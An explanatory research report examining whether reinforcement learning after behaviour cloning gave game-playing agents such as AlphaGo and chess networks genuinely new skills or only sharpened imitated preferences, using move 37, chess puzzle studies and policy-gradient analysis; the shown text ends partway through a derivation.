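# Tests for whether reinforcement learning gave a game agent new skills or sharpened what it had imitated

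## Cloned policies, reinforcement learning and two readings of a gain

Some game-playing programs learn in two stages. A neural network first learns to copy moves from recorded games. It then plays for itself, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards moves that earned a reward, such as a won game or a solved puzzle. The second stage usually makes the program stronger. The network may have learned to find moves it could not find after the first stage, or it may only choose more reliably among moves it already rated highly. Either change produces more wins, so a win rate alone rarely shows which one happened, and researchers working on Go, chess and Minecraft have turned to more detailed measurements.

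### Policies and clones

Both stages train a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each available move in a position. Here the policy is a neural network, and the probability it gives to move a in position s is usually written p(a|s). The network computes a raw score for every legal move, and a final step called a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A program can then use top-move play, which always takes the most probable move, or sampled play, which draws a move at random according to the probabilities, so that a move with probability 0.6 is chosen about six times in ten.

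Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the moves in someone else's games. For each recorded position, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the move the player made. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, write the quantity to minimise as −log p(a|s), where a is the move and s is the position. It is about 0.69 when the network gives the recorded move a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives one in a hundred. Over a large collection of games, the average is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often the players choose each move.

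The resulting policy is the clone, and nothing in its training refers to winning. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) contrast the question "What move will a human play?" with "What move should be played?" A clone is trained only to predict what a human will play, so a good one gives a common blunder a higher probability than a strong move that few people find.

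AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, shows the whole sequence. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a clone to predict human moves. Their data held 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go server by strong amateurs ranked 6 to 9 dan, and they set aside one million of those positions for testing. The clone's top move matched the human's in 57.0% of the test positions, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The 57.0% came from a larger network whose predictions they averaged over the eight rotations and reflections of the board; the network of the size AlphaGo used in matches scored 55.4%. When the top move didn't match, the human's move may still have been the clone's second choice.

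### Reinforcement learning from the same weights

AlphaGo's second policy had the same structure as the clone and started from the clone's weights. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each game's result z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every move the policy had made, training shifted the weights in the direction that raises log p(a|s), multiplied by z. This is the cloning update applied to the policy's own moves instead of a human's, with the game's result setting the sign. It rewards every move of a won game, including poor ones, but poor moves occur more often in losses, so the errors tend to cancel over many games. Training ran for 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took a day, compared with about three weeks for the clone. The RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the clone.

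Methods of this kind go by the name of policy-gradient learning, and a little algebra shows why one might expect sharpening from them. In a single position, the average push on a move's raw score is

p(a|s) × (Q(a) − V),

where Q(a) is the average result after move a and V is the average result over all the moves the policy might play. The first factor is the policy's own probability. A move that the clone plays once in a thousand games gets a tiny push however good it is, because it hardly ever appears in a game. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe the limiting case: once a move's probability reaches zero, training never observes its reward again and no update can bring it back.

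The second factor, Q(a), is another obstacle because it is the average result when the current policy plays the rest of the game. A deep sacrifice is therefore not rewarded if the policy cannot follow it up. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) draws the same distinction in chess, between a position's value when a cloned human policy continues the game and its value under near-optimal play, which the engine Stockfish approximates.

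I would be wrong to treat this as a proof that reinforcement learning can only sharpen, and the algebra itself says so.

It describes one position in isolation, but a network shares its weights across all positions, so training on one position can make a move more likely in another where the policy never tried it. The pushes also compound, because a move whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 gets twice the push next time. Finding out whether rare moves become more likely in practice requires measurement.

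AlphaGo added a value network and tree search. The value network learned to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the RL policy played against itself. The tree search looked ahead from the current position by repeatedly following promising moves and replies. On each pass, it favored moves with good results so far and added a bonus for moves that the policy rated probable and the search had seldom visited. After many passes, the program played the move it had visited most.

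The clone guided this search. Although the RL policy was the stronger player, Silver and colleagues found that the clone worked better in search, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves" while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. That would fit sharpening, but they report no measure of diversity. Much of AlphaGo's strength also came from search. On the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, Silver and colleagues rated the clone without search at 1,517 and the full program on a single machine at 2,890. The moves AlphaGo played in its matches, such as move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, therefore came from the clone, value network and search together.

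### Two readings of the gain

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The table gives each move's probability under the clone and under two policies that RL might produce from the clone.

| Move | Clone | RL policy that sharpens | RL policy that reorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.658 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.337 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

The sharpening policy comes from cubing each of the clone's probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which keeps the moves in the order A, B, C. Sharpening in general means moving probability towards moves the clone already favoured, without changing which moves it favours. If A is the winning move, sampled play succeeds 66% of the time instead of 50%, though the policy has learned nothing about the position that wasn't already in the clone's ranking. If C is the winning move, sharpening lowers the success rate from 10% to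 0.5%. Under top-move play, sharpening changes nothing, since both policies always play A.

The reordering policy plays C 80% of the time. If C wins, this looks like a new skill, meaning success that the clone does not reach under a stated budget of attempts or a stated way of choosing moves. Many cases fall between sharpening and a new skill. For example, an RL policy that gave A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.46 would have changed the clone's most likely move, which is more than sharpening, but few people would call B a discovery.

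Much of the current argument concerns language models, which are trained in the same two stages. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, distinguish uncovering successful behaviour that the starting model rarely shows from concentrating probability on solutions it already finds easily. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, describe the disagreement. Yue and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens, Yuan and colleagues hold that it combines existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues report both. Shen and colleagues studied the question in chess because a program can list every legal move and check the quality of each.

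The definition of sharpening also depends on what counts as a choice. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines it over whole responses, as any process that tilts a model towards responses it is more certain of. In a game, the likeliest line of play may not start with the likeliest first move. Suppose the clone follows A with any of five continuations, equally likely, and follows B with one continuation nine times in ten. Each line through A then has probability 0.10, and the main line through B has 0.36. A policy that concentrates on the likeliest line will therefore open with B. It has sharpened the clone's distribution over lines, even though it has reversed the clone's ranking of the two first moves.

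### Why "could the clone have played this?" has no yes-or-no answer

Asking whether the clone could have played a particular game is uninformative, because a softmax gives every legal move a probability above zero. The answer is always yes, even for a perfect game. But if a game requires 40 correct moves and the clone gives each a probability of one half, it will play all 40 about once in a trillion games.

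A useful test must set a threshold for how improbable is too improbable, the number of attempts the clone gets, or how it chooses its moves. These choices can change the result, as move C in the table shows. If the clone always plays its top move, it never finds C. If it samples its moves, it has about a 90% chance of finding C at least once in 22 independent attempts. The RL policy has therefore gained a new skill by the first standard but very little by the second.

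Thresholds also need care, because one that suits one game may be a poor fit for another. Shen and colleagues place a move in the clone's tail, the set of moves with very low probability, when its probability falls below 0.05. Silver and colleagues estimate that a position has roughly 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, so 0.05 is less than twice an equal share of the probability in chess and more than twelve times an equal share in Go.

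Researchers on language models define a gain relative to a sampling budget. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, count the problems that a model gains and loses through reinforcement learning at stated numbers of samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) follows their scheme, giving the starting and trained models the same budget and sorting problems into those solved by both, only by the starting model, only by the trained model, or by neither. Problems that only the trained model solves are the candidates for new skill, but the starting model may have failed some of them by chance. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all of 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

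Five kinds of measurement follow from these choices:

- The clone's probability for a move that the RL policy plays, or the move's rank in the clone's ordering, shows how far down the clone's list the move stood.
- Comparison with an artificially sharpened clone shows how much of the RL policy's play or strength sharpening alone can reproduce.
- Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, shows whether the clone catches up when it gets more tries.
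- KL divergence measures, in nats, how much the two policies' probability distributions differ, and its value depends on which policy comes first.
- A probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity from the clone's internal activations, shows whether the clone already carries information that its moves do not reveal.

### Clones of people and clones of search programs

AlphaGo's cloned policy imitated human players, and so does Maia, the chess network of McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg. They trained nine versions on online games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and had each choose moves without tree search. Each version was best at predicting the moves of players rated near its training band.

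Other networks learn in the same way by imitating a chess engine. In their cloning experiments, Ruoss and colleagues took positions from human games but replaced the humans' moves with Stockfish's choices. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself, provides a richer target. The network learns to match the share of Leela's search that went to each move, so it learns a whole distribution from every position.

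Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained one network design on both sorts of data, which makes the contrast unusually clean. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time. The version trained on Leela's searches solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles with top-move play and no search of its own. Engines do often agree with people, but *Maia-2*, a 2024 paper on an earlier human clone, notes that they "predict" human moves only where

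 near-optimal play and human play happen to overlap. The model in *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's separate networks with a single one for the whole range of skill.

The distinction matters because some of the best evidence comes from networks that imitate search, such as the Leela network to which Miłosz and colleagues applied reinforcement learning. A human clone gives a low probability to a move it predicts people seldom play, but the move may still be excellent. A low probability from a search-imitating network is a much better sign that a move is bad, because the network is predicting that a strong search would spend little effort on it. Reinforcement learning probably has fewer good moves to find among those such a network rates as unlikely, so a failure to find any is weak evidence about what it could do with a human clone. Leela's games also came from a program that reinforcement learning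 had already shaped.

The starting policy of Shen and colleagues fits neither type exactly, because it was a human clone that had already had some training in tactics. They trained their networks first on human games, then on puzzle solutions with sample lines of play, and only then with reinforcement learning.

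## The clone's probability for a single move: AlphaGo's move 37

The simplest test is to show the clone a position from the stronger agent's game and check the clone's probability for the move the stronger agent played there. A probability of 0.4 means the move was already one of the clone's favourites. At 0.0001, sampling from the clone would produce the move about once in ten thousand visits to the position, so something that came after cloning must explain why the stronger agent chose it.

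The best-known number of this kind comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone set diagonally against an opposing stone on the side nearer the centre. Shoulder hits are common, but players hardly ever make them on the fifth line from the edge, as AlphaGo did. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

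### What the one in ten thousand measures

After the game, David Silver, who led the project, checked how AlphaGo had arrived at the move. He told Wired, in an article reposted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), that the program had estimated the probability of a human playing it at one in ten thousand. Google repeated the figure after the match as the chance "of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page shortens this to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which could be misread as the chance that AlphaGo itself would play the move.

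The number is the probability the clone gave the move. During that game, a member of the AlphaGo team told viewers about a policy network that learned from high-level games "to imitate those players", according to Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the documentary about the match. The film then presents the figure as evidence that AlphaGo went beyond its human guide. Google DeepMind (2026) still presents the move as showing an "ability to go beyond mimicking human experts".

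That seems fair for the program as a whole, because AlphaGo played a move that its clone would almost never have played. But the RL policy didn't choose AlphaGo's moves in the match. Whether reinforcement learning had taught a policy to favour move 37 depends on how the search arrived at it.

### How the search reached the move

At every step of a simulation, which is one pass of AlphaGo's search, the program takes the move with the highest total of Q, the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus u:

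u = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the clone's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that then took the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. For a move that no simulation has tried, n is zero and the bonus is c × P × √N. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable* (2017), wondered whether the search might never have sampled move 37. With enough simulations, it would have sampled the move, because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing with N.

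How many simulations that takes depends heavily on P. Suppose the search's current favourite has a value 0.1 higher than the one the search assumes for an untried move. AlphaGo's values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.1 is five percentage points of winning probability. With c = 5 and P = 0.0001, the untried move gets its first visit when

5 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.1,

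so √N = 200 and N = 40,000. The true number is somewhat higher, because the favourite has a small bonus of its own. The constants are illustrative: Silver and colleagues used c = 5 in the version that beat Fan Hui, and DeepMind revised the program before it met Lee.

| Clone's probability P | Simulations before the first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 400 |
| 0.0001 | 40,000 |
| 0.00007 | about 82,000 |

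Every tenfold drop in a move's probability multiplies the number of simulations before its first visit by a hundred. Even so, 40,000 simulations was not many for this program. Andy Okun, reporting on Silver's 2017 talk in China, wrote that the version that played Lee studied 100,000 moves per second. If one simulation counts as one move studied, the first visit would have come in under half a second.

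AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so a first visit is not enough to get a move played. In the example, the favourite has nearly all of the first 40,000 visits, and the new move needs about as many to overtake it. It gets them only if its average result stays high while the search looks for good replies. The search runs longer when the most-visited move is not the highest-valued one, which helps moves that are first visited late.

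The quoted figure is also harder to interpret because Silver and colleagues adjusted the clone's probabilities before the search used them, with what they call a softmax temperature of 0.67. A temperature below one normally sharpens a distribution, but they write the number as an exponent on the policy, and an exponent below one flattens it. In a position where four moves share nearly all the probability, flattening would raise a raw probability of 0.0001 to roughly 0.001, and the first visit would come after a few hundred simulations. Sharpening would cut it to about 0.000002 and delay the first visit until a hundred million simulations, which would take more than a quarter of an hour at the speed Silver gave. AlphaGo did play the move, so either the adjustment flattened the distribution, or Silver read the figure after the adjustment, or the value gap was much smaller than 0.1, but his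 account doesn't settle which.

### What made the move look good

The clone's low probability for move 37 made the search less likely to visit it, so a high Q must have accounted for its visits. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, Q averages, with equal weight, the value network's estimates of who will win and the results of rollouts, in which a small, fast policy plays the game to the end. The rollout policy also learned from human games, so Bailey argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, and therefore from self-play.

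That is probably right, but it doesn't strictly follow. A rollout begins with the unusual stone already on the board, so ordinary moves from then on could show that the stone is useful, even if the policy choosing those moves would never have played it.

Bailey also suggests that a retrained AlphaGo might have missed the move, because self-play might never have explored anything like it. The way Silver and colleagues trained the value network was a partial safeguard against this. For each training example, they let the clone play the first part of a game, inserted one move drawn uniformly at random from the legal ones, and let the RL policy play the rest. The network learned from the position right after the random move. With about 250 legal moves, any given one is inserted in about one game in 250, forty times as often as a move that the clone plays once in ten thousand. The training data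 therefore included some positions reached by moves that neither policy would have chosen.

For the match with Lee, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the full program, including search, played against itself. This makes the RL policy's connection to move 37 more indirect.

Silver and colleagues also tested the earlier version with parts removed, in a tournament played at five seconds a move. The complete single-machine program rated 2,890 Elo. It fell to 2,416 without the value network, and to 2,077 when a simpler pattern-based policy replaced the clone. That program used the RL policy only to generate games for the value network, so the RL policy contributed at most about 474 points, the drop from removing that network. It probably contributed less, because a value network built from the clone's own games also worked, though less well. These ratings are averages over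 many games, and move 37 could have been an exception.

A direct answer would need the search records for move 37. Silver and colleagues published such records for one move in an informal game against Fan Hui. They gave the value network's estimate for each candidate move, the average results with the value network alone and with rollouts alone, the clone's probabilities, and each move's share of the simulations. They left out clone probabilities below 0.1%, so that part of the display would not have included a move like 37. DeepMind's accounts of the Lee match give only the clone's probability for move 37. They don't give the RL policy's probability for the same move, which is the number most relevant to sharpening and may have been no higher than the clone's.

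### Lee Sedol's move 78

In the fourth game, which Lee won, he wedged a white stone between two black ones on move 78. Google gave this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance. In the film's transcript, the team reads 0.007% off the screen, or about 1 in 14,000, so the published figure is rounded. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), the team then searched the program for bugs and found none, and team member Ioannis Antonoglou attributed the problem to Lee's move.

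So Lee, a human, played a move that the clone rated about as unlikely as move 37. He doesn't seem to have thought of it as a long shot, since the team recalls in the film that he said it was the only move. The clone's probability of 0.00007 is far too low as an estimate of how likely Lee himself was to play it.

This undercuts the inference from the clone's one-in-ten-thousand probability for move 37 to the claim that no human would have found it. The move was still out of the clone's reach on any ordinary budget, since a clone sampling its moves would need about 23,000 attempts at the position for a 90% chance of playing it at least once. This report defines a new skill relative to the clone and a stated budget, so some of the people whose play the clone was meant to resemble may still have been able to find the move.

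The selection formula may also explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the wedge. While it was choosing its earlier moves, Lee's possible replies lay deeper in the tree, where each position receives only a fraction of the simulations. At a position with 1,000 simulations, an untried reply with P = 0.00007 has a bonus of about 0.011, far too little to overcome a value gap of 0.1, so the search would not have explored it. This can't be the full explanation, though, because AlphaGo kept playing badly after move 78, when the stone was already on the board and its prior no longer mattered.

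### Whether a probability of 0.0001 can be trusted

A clone's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often people play the moves. For example, people should play one in ten thousand of the moves it rates at 0.0001. Silver and colleagues report how often the clone's top move matched the human's, which depends only on the move it ranks first. They report no test of calibration, at low probabilities or any others.

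AlphaGo's developers had the data for a rough check of the clone's probabilities. Their million test positions contained about 250 million legal moves. If 100 million of those had probabilities near 0.0001, people should have played about 10,000 of them, and a count far from that would have exposed an error in the overall rate. Checking one particular kind of move is much harder. Suppose 2,000 of the test positions allowed a comparable fifth-line shoulder hit and nobody played it. Even if the true rate were 0.0015, fifteen times the clone's figure, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such moves.

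The clone's probabilities may contain errors. Averaging over rotations and reflections of the board raised the accuracy of Silver and colleagues' larger network from 55.9% to 57.0%. Averaging can help only if the network gives the same position different probabilities in different orientations. In play, AlphaGo picked one orientation at random for each evaluation, so move 37 might have had a different probability in another orientation. The network of the size used in matches was also more accurate on its training positions (58.0%) than on the test positions (55.4%). Such overfitting tends to make a network too confident, with its smallest probabilities too small.

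Work on a newer clone supports the same conclusion. HumanSL, a network for the open-source Go program KataGo, learned to imitate a large collection of human games. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda made its play more human-like by adjusting its probabilities according to each move's distance from the previous one. That adjustment should have helped little if HumanSL had already matched how people choose between near and distant moves.

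The published version of the clone learned from the games of strong amateurs on the KGS server, so one in ten thousand is an estimate for that population. Moreover, 35.4% of the games were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones and both sides have reason to play differently. The claims about move 37 concern stronger players. The Wired article says AlphaGo knew that a professional would not make the move, and Fan Hui says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that no experienced player would have. A professional's chance of playing it could be higher or lower than the clone's estimate, and move 78 shows how far the clone's figure can be from the right one for a particular professional.

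A clone of professional players would give a better estimate. It would have to learn only from games played before March 2016, because players have studied move 37 since then and some will have copied it. Nobody appears to have published even HumanSL's probability for the move.

### One move out of several hundred

Silver looked up the probability of move 37 because people were already praising it. AlphaGo made several hundred moves in the match. Hassabis reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that the last game alone ran to 280 moves, half of them AlphaGo's. Without the clone's probabilities for AlphaGo's other moves, we can't tell whether move 37 was rare or whether AlphaGo played moves this unlikely in every game.

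Unlikely moves are also more common, taken together, than "one in ten thousand" suggests. Suppose that 100 of the 250 legal moves in a typical position each have a probability of 0.0001, for a total of 1%. If the clone is calibrated, people play one of these moves about once in every hundred turns, or roughly once per player in a long game. Most are presumably mistakes or odd choices whose probability nobody checks afterwards. In the fourth game, after Lee's wedge, AlphaGo itself played a series of moves that the commentators called inhuman and plainly mistaken. The clone may well have given some of them a lower probability than move 37.

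The test therefore also needs to measure whether the move was good. As DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis says in the Google Arts & Culture account, anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random. Later evidence suggests that AlphaGo's move was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviewed the game with KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. Reactions at the time are a poorer guide. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that the match commentators first suspected a misclick and only later came to approve of the move, and argues that nobody present understood Go well enough to judge it.

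KataGo's agreement makes it unlikely that move 37 was a blunder that went unpunished. But people picked this example out of several hundred moves when they already knew the result, and KataGo's agreement doesn't correct for that. Correcting for it requires a set of positions chosen before anyone looks at the probabilities, and an independent way to grade the moves.

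## Probability and rank before and after reinforcement learning across many chess positions

Chess puzzles provide a set of positions fixed in advance, each with a correct answer, which the case of move 37 lacked. A puzzle on the website Lichess is a position from a real game with a marked solution, usually the only winning move at each turn, and a difficulty rating that reflects how often people solve it. For every puzzle, a researcher records the probability and rank that the policy assigns to the correct move before and after reinforcement learning.

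Rank alone doesn't show how much probability a correct move must gain to become the agent's top choice. A correct move ranked second might have a probability of 0.45 against the top move's 0.50, or 0.02 against 0.97. Probability alone doesn't determine rank either, because a move with a probability of 0.2 can be the top choice in a quiet position and a distant second in a sharp one.

The test needs the rank that the starting policy itself gave each move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess and used an engine to rank the model's chosen moves among all the legal ones. Reinforcement learning shifted the choices substantially towards better moves. This establishes that play improved, but an engine's ranking doesn't show whether the model already somewhat favoured the better moves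 before reinforcement learning.

### Human games, reasoning traces and puzzles

Shen and colleagues trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters in three stages. The first stage used human blitz and rapid games played on Lichess in 2022, balanced across ratings from 800 to 3000. Each game is encoded as a string of tokens, four to a move, and the network learns to predict the next token. The researchers removed every game that passed through a position in their puzzle sets, so the network couldn't have memorised the moves people played there.

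The second stage used 33,000 puzzles with reasoning traces, which list possible continuations purely in chess moves. To make a trace, the researchers had a pretrained network propose eight first moves and play out several short continuations from each. They merged lines that began alike into a tree, wrote the tree out branch by branch, and added the continuation that a checker such as Stockfish rated best. The network learned from these traces to write out candidate lines before choosing one.

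The last training stage was reinforcement learning on 62,300 puzzles, 70% of them from the two easiest of five difficulty bands. The network made eight attempts at each puzzle. An attempt scored 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm compared each score with the average of the eight. If all eight failed, every score equaled the average, so the network learned nothing from that puzzle's reward. If the network finds a solution once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include it.

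The test set held 1,480 other puzzles. For the move-by-move analysis, Shen and colleagues followed one 50-million-parameter network through 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The network's probability for a move depends on the trace it has just written, so they sampled 128 traces per puzzle, computed the probability of every legal move after each trace, and averaged the results. These averages are noisy near their threshold. If a move gets nearly all the probability after a few traces and none after the rest, the estimate of a true average of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02.

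They then sorted the positions by what happened to the correct move:

| Category | Before reinforcement learning | Afterwards | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth amplification | In the top three | In the top three | Its probability rose |
| Tail discovery | Outside the top three, below 0.05 | In the top three | None |
| Top-k correction (k = 3) | Outside the top three, at 0.05 or more | In the top three | None |
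| Ground-truth regression | In the top three | Outside the top three | None |
| Wrong-mode amplification | Outside the top three | Outside the top three | The original favourite, a wrong move, stayed in the top three and gained probability |

Everything else goes into a sixth group.

Amplification is the most common outcome on easy puzzles. As the puzzles get harder, tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification both take larger shares, so the same training raises the probability of correct moves the model had ranked low and of wrong moves it already favored. Shen and colleagues plot these shares over training and base their conclusion on the direction of the trend.

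On one puzzle from the hardest band, the network gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move after the first stage and almost none to the correct one. Training on traces spread the probability over many moves but left the correct move unlikely. Reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most probable, though another wrong move kept a sizeable share.

The definition of tail discovery doesn't require the correct move to gain probability. Suppose the starting policy gives its first four moves 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.04, and the correct move is the fourth. If the RL policy puts 0.97 on the first move and 0.01 on the correct one, the correct move may now rank second and count as a discovery, even though the policy plays it a quarter as often as before. Such cases could plausibly occur, because the network's move probabilities became much more concentrated during training.

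The definition can also misclassify discoveries as amplification. For example, it counts a correct move as amplified if the move ranked third before reinforcement learning, with a probability of 0.01 behind moves at 0.95 and 0.02, and rose to 0.60 afterward.

### Self-play from a network that imitates search

Miłosz and colleagues started from a much stronger policy, the 191-million-parameter Leela network, which was trained to imitate search. It played 1,024 games against itself in parallel, without search, and each game advanced by one move per training step. This produced about 2.05 million moves over 2,000 steps.

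Training did not wait for a game to finish before judging a move. The network also estimates the expected score for the side to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The advantage of a move is

A = (1 − v(after)) − v(before),

where v(after) is the opponent's expected score once the move is on the board. If the player's expected score was 0.5 and the opponent's is now 0.2, the move has an advantage of 0.3.

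The runs differed in whether and how they discouraged the policy from collapsing onto a few moves. One had no safeguard, and one had a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves. Two others penalised departures from the starting policy. The main version of this penalty applied when the RL policy dropped moves to which the starting policy had given high probability, and the alternative applied when it favoured moves to which the starting policy had given low probability.

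Their largest test used 100,000 puzzles, which contain 231,739 positions where the solver has to move. The starting network's top move was wrong in 6,840 of them. A position counts as recovered if the RL policy's top move is correct. The main variant recovered 1,595 and the alternative 1,560, and the starting probability of the correct move largely predicted which:

| Starting probability of the correct move | Positions the starting network got wrong | Share recovered |
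|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 390 | None |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 0.3 | 2,208 | About 41% |

Recovery also varied with the correct move's rank. Before reinforcement learning, the correct move ranked second in 71% of the positions the agent got wrong, and 29% of those recovered. The recovery rate fell to 11% when the correct move ranked third and about 5% when it ranked fourth or fifth. Neither variant recovered any of the 186 positions where the correct move ranked sixth or lower. Miłosz and colleagues call the overall pattern "near-miss promotion". In recovered positions, the wrong favourite had led by a median of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points in positions that stayed wrong.

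Almost any change to a network's weights will change its top move in some positions where two moves were nearly tied, so the number of newly solved puzzles needs to be compared with the number of newly failed ones. The main variant solved 1,405 puzzles that the starting network had failed, and failed 383 that the starting network had solved. In the newly solved puzzles, the correct move's probability rose by 36 percentage points on average. Random changes to the weights would be unlikely to produce either that surplus of solved puzzles or gains that large.

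The starting network could already evaluate some of the recovered moves. Miłosz and colleagues illustrate six recoveries, and in five of them the starting network's expected score for the winning move was 17 to 50 points higher than for the move it played. One of these winning moves was a queen sacrifice that forces mate. The network estimated the expected score at 100% for the sacrifice and at most 62% for any alternative, but its policy ranked the sacrifice third. In these cases, reinforcement learning brought the network's choice of move into line with its existing evaluation, which is hard to call a new skill.

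The table's first row shows no recoveries in 390 positions, so this training recipe's true recovery rate is unlikely to be above 0.8%. The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from one starting network, one run of each variant and 2,000 steps.

### Why only one study found buried moves

The disagreement comes partly from scoring. Miłosz and colleagues require a move to reach first place, whereas Shen and colleagues require only the top three. Nearly nine in ten of the main variant's recoveries were moves that started second, and Shen and colleagues would classify all of these as amplification. A move that climbed from tenth to third would count as a tail discovery for Shen and colleagues but as a continued failure for Miłosz and colleagues.

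That can't be the whole explanation, because the correct move in the hardest-band example did reach first place. Counting the other tail discoveries that did would take little new work, because anyone could rescore the saved networks by top move. The collection *Chess RL Models* holds 680 of them, from 28 of the reinforcement learning runs.

The other candidate explanations are untested, because the two studies differ in all of them at once and the comparisons within each study don't separate them. Miłosz and colleagues varied the regularisation and held the rest of the training fixed, but they broke recoveries down by starting probability only for the two variants that penalised departures from the starting policy. Shen and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount of pretraining, but they sorted the moves of only one network into categories.

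The Leela network solved 60% of puzzles rated 2400 or higher before any reinforcement learning, while the networks of Shen and colleagues rarely solve puzzles above that rating. Few of the moves the Leela network gave low probability were probably good, and those few may be the ones it is worst at judging. But a weak start doesn't guarantee discoveries. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that language models trained on chess with reinforcement learning all levelled off far below expert play, and attributes this to their poor understanding of chess before that training. If starting strength matters, discoveries may be most likely when it is moderate.

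Shen and colleagues rewarded their network for solving puzzles and tested it on puzzles. By step 750 it had made about 1.5 million attempts, or three passes through the training set. Self-play produced a similar number of individual moves, but it rewarded good results in whole games, where many positions have no tactic to find.

A comparison by Miłosz and colleagues provides some evidence that the training target matters. They trained the same Leela network for 2,000 steps directly on the solutions to other puzzles, without reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the test puzzles rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, compared with 94.87% for the main self-play variant, though it became a far weaker player in full games. The network could evidently learn more tactics in that many steps than it did through self-play. However, direct training raises the correct move's score no matter how rarely the policy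 would play it, so this run differs from self-play in more than its target. We also don't know whether the puzzle-trained network recovered any of the 390 tail positions.

When a network writes a reasoning trace before it moves, reinforcement learning can raise a move's probability by making the network mention the move more often, or choose it more often once mentioned. Suppose the chance of a mention rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the chance of choosing the move after a mention rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the network only plays moves it has mentioned, these two moderate improvements raise the move's probability from 0.02 to 0.24, which takes it out of the tail of the distribution.

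Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved both steps. Traces included the correct move more often, and the network more often committed to the best candidate it had listed. This seems to me the most promising untested explanation, but they used traces in all their reinforcement learning runs, so there is no run without traces for comparison.

Both groups regularised training by penalising departures from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.01 in the Leela runs and 0.001 in the others. The heavier penalty is unlikely to explain why nothing turned up in the tail. Under the alternative variant's penalty, the best policy in a single position multiplies the starting odds between two moves by e^(gap/weight), where the gap is the difference in expected score. A gap of 0.1 and a weight of 0.01 give a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which would make a move that started at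 0.01 by far the most likely. The penalty might slow a good move's rise, but it would not keep the move in the tail for ever. A breakdown for the run without any safeguard would help to settle this.

### How long a rare move takes to learn

Suppose a position has two moves, and the policy plays the better one with probability p. If the better move's average result is higher by d, the policy's average result is pd above the worse move's average. The better move therefore has an advantage of (1 − p)d, and the worse move has an advantage of −pd.

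As before, the push on each move's raw score is its probability times its advantage. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, start from the same rule. It gives

better move: p(1 − p)d
worse move: −p(1 − p)d

The gap between the two scores therefore grows at 2p(1 − p)d. That gap is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and converting log-odds back to a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p):

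dp/dt = 2d × p²(1 − p)²

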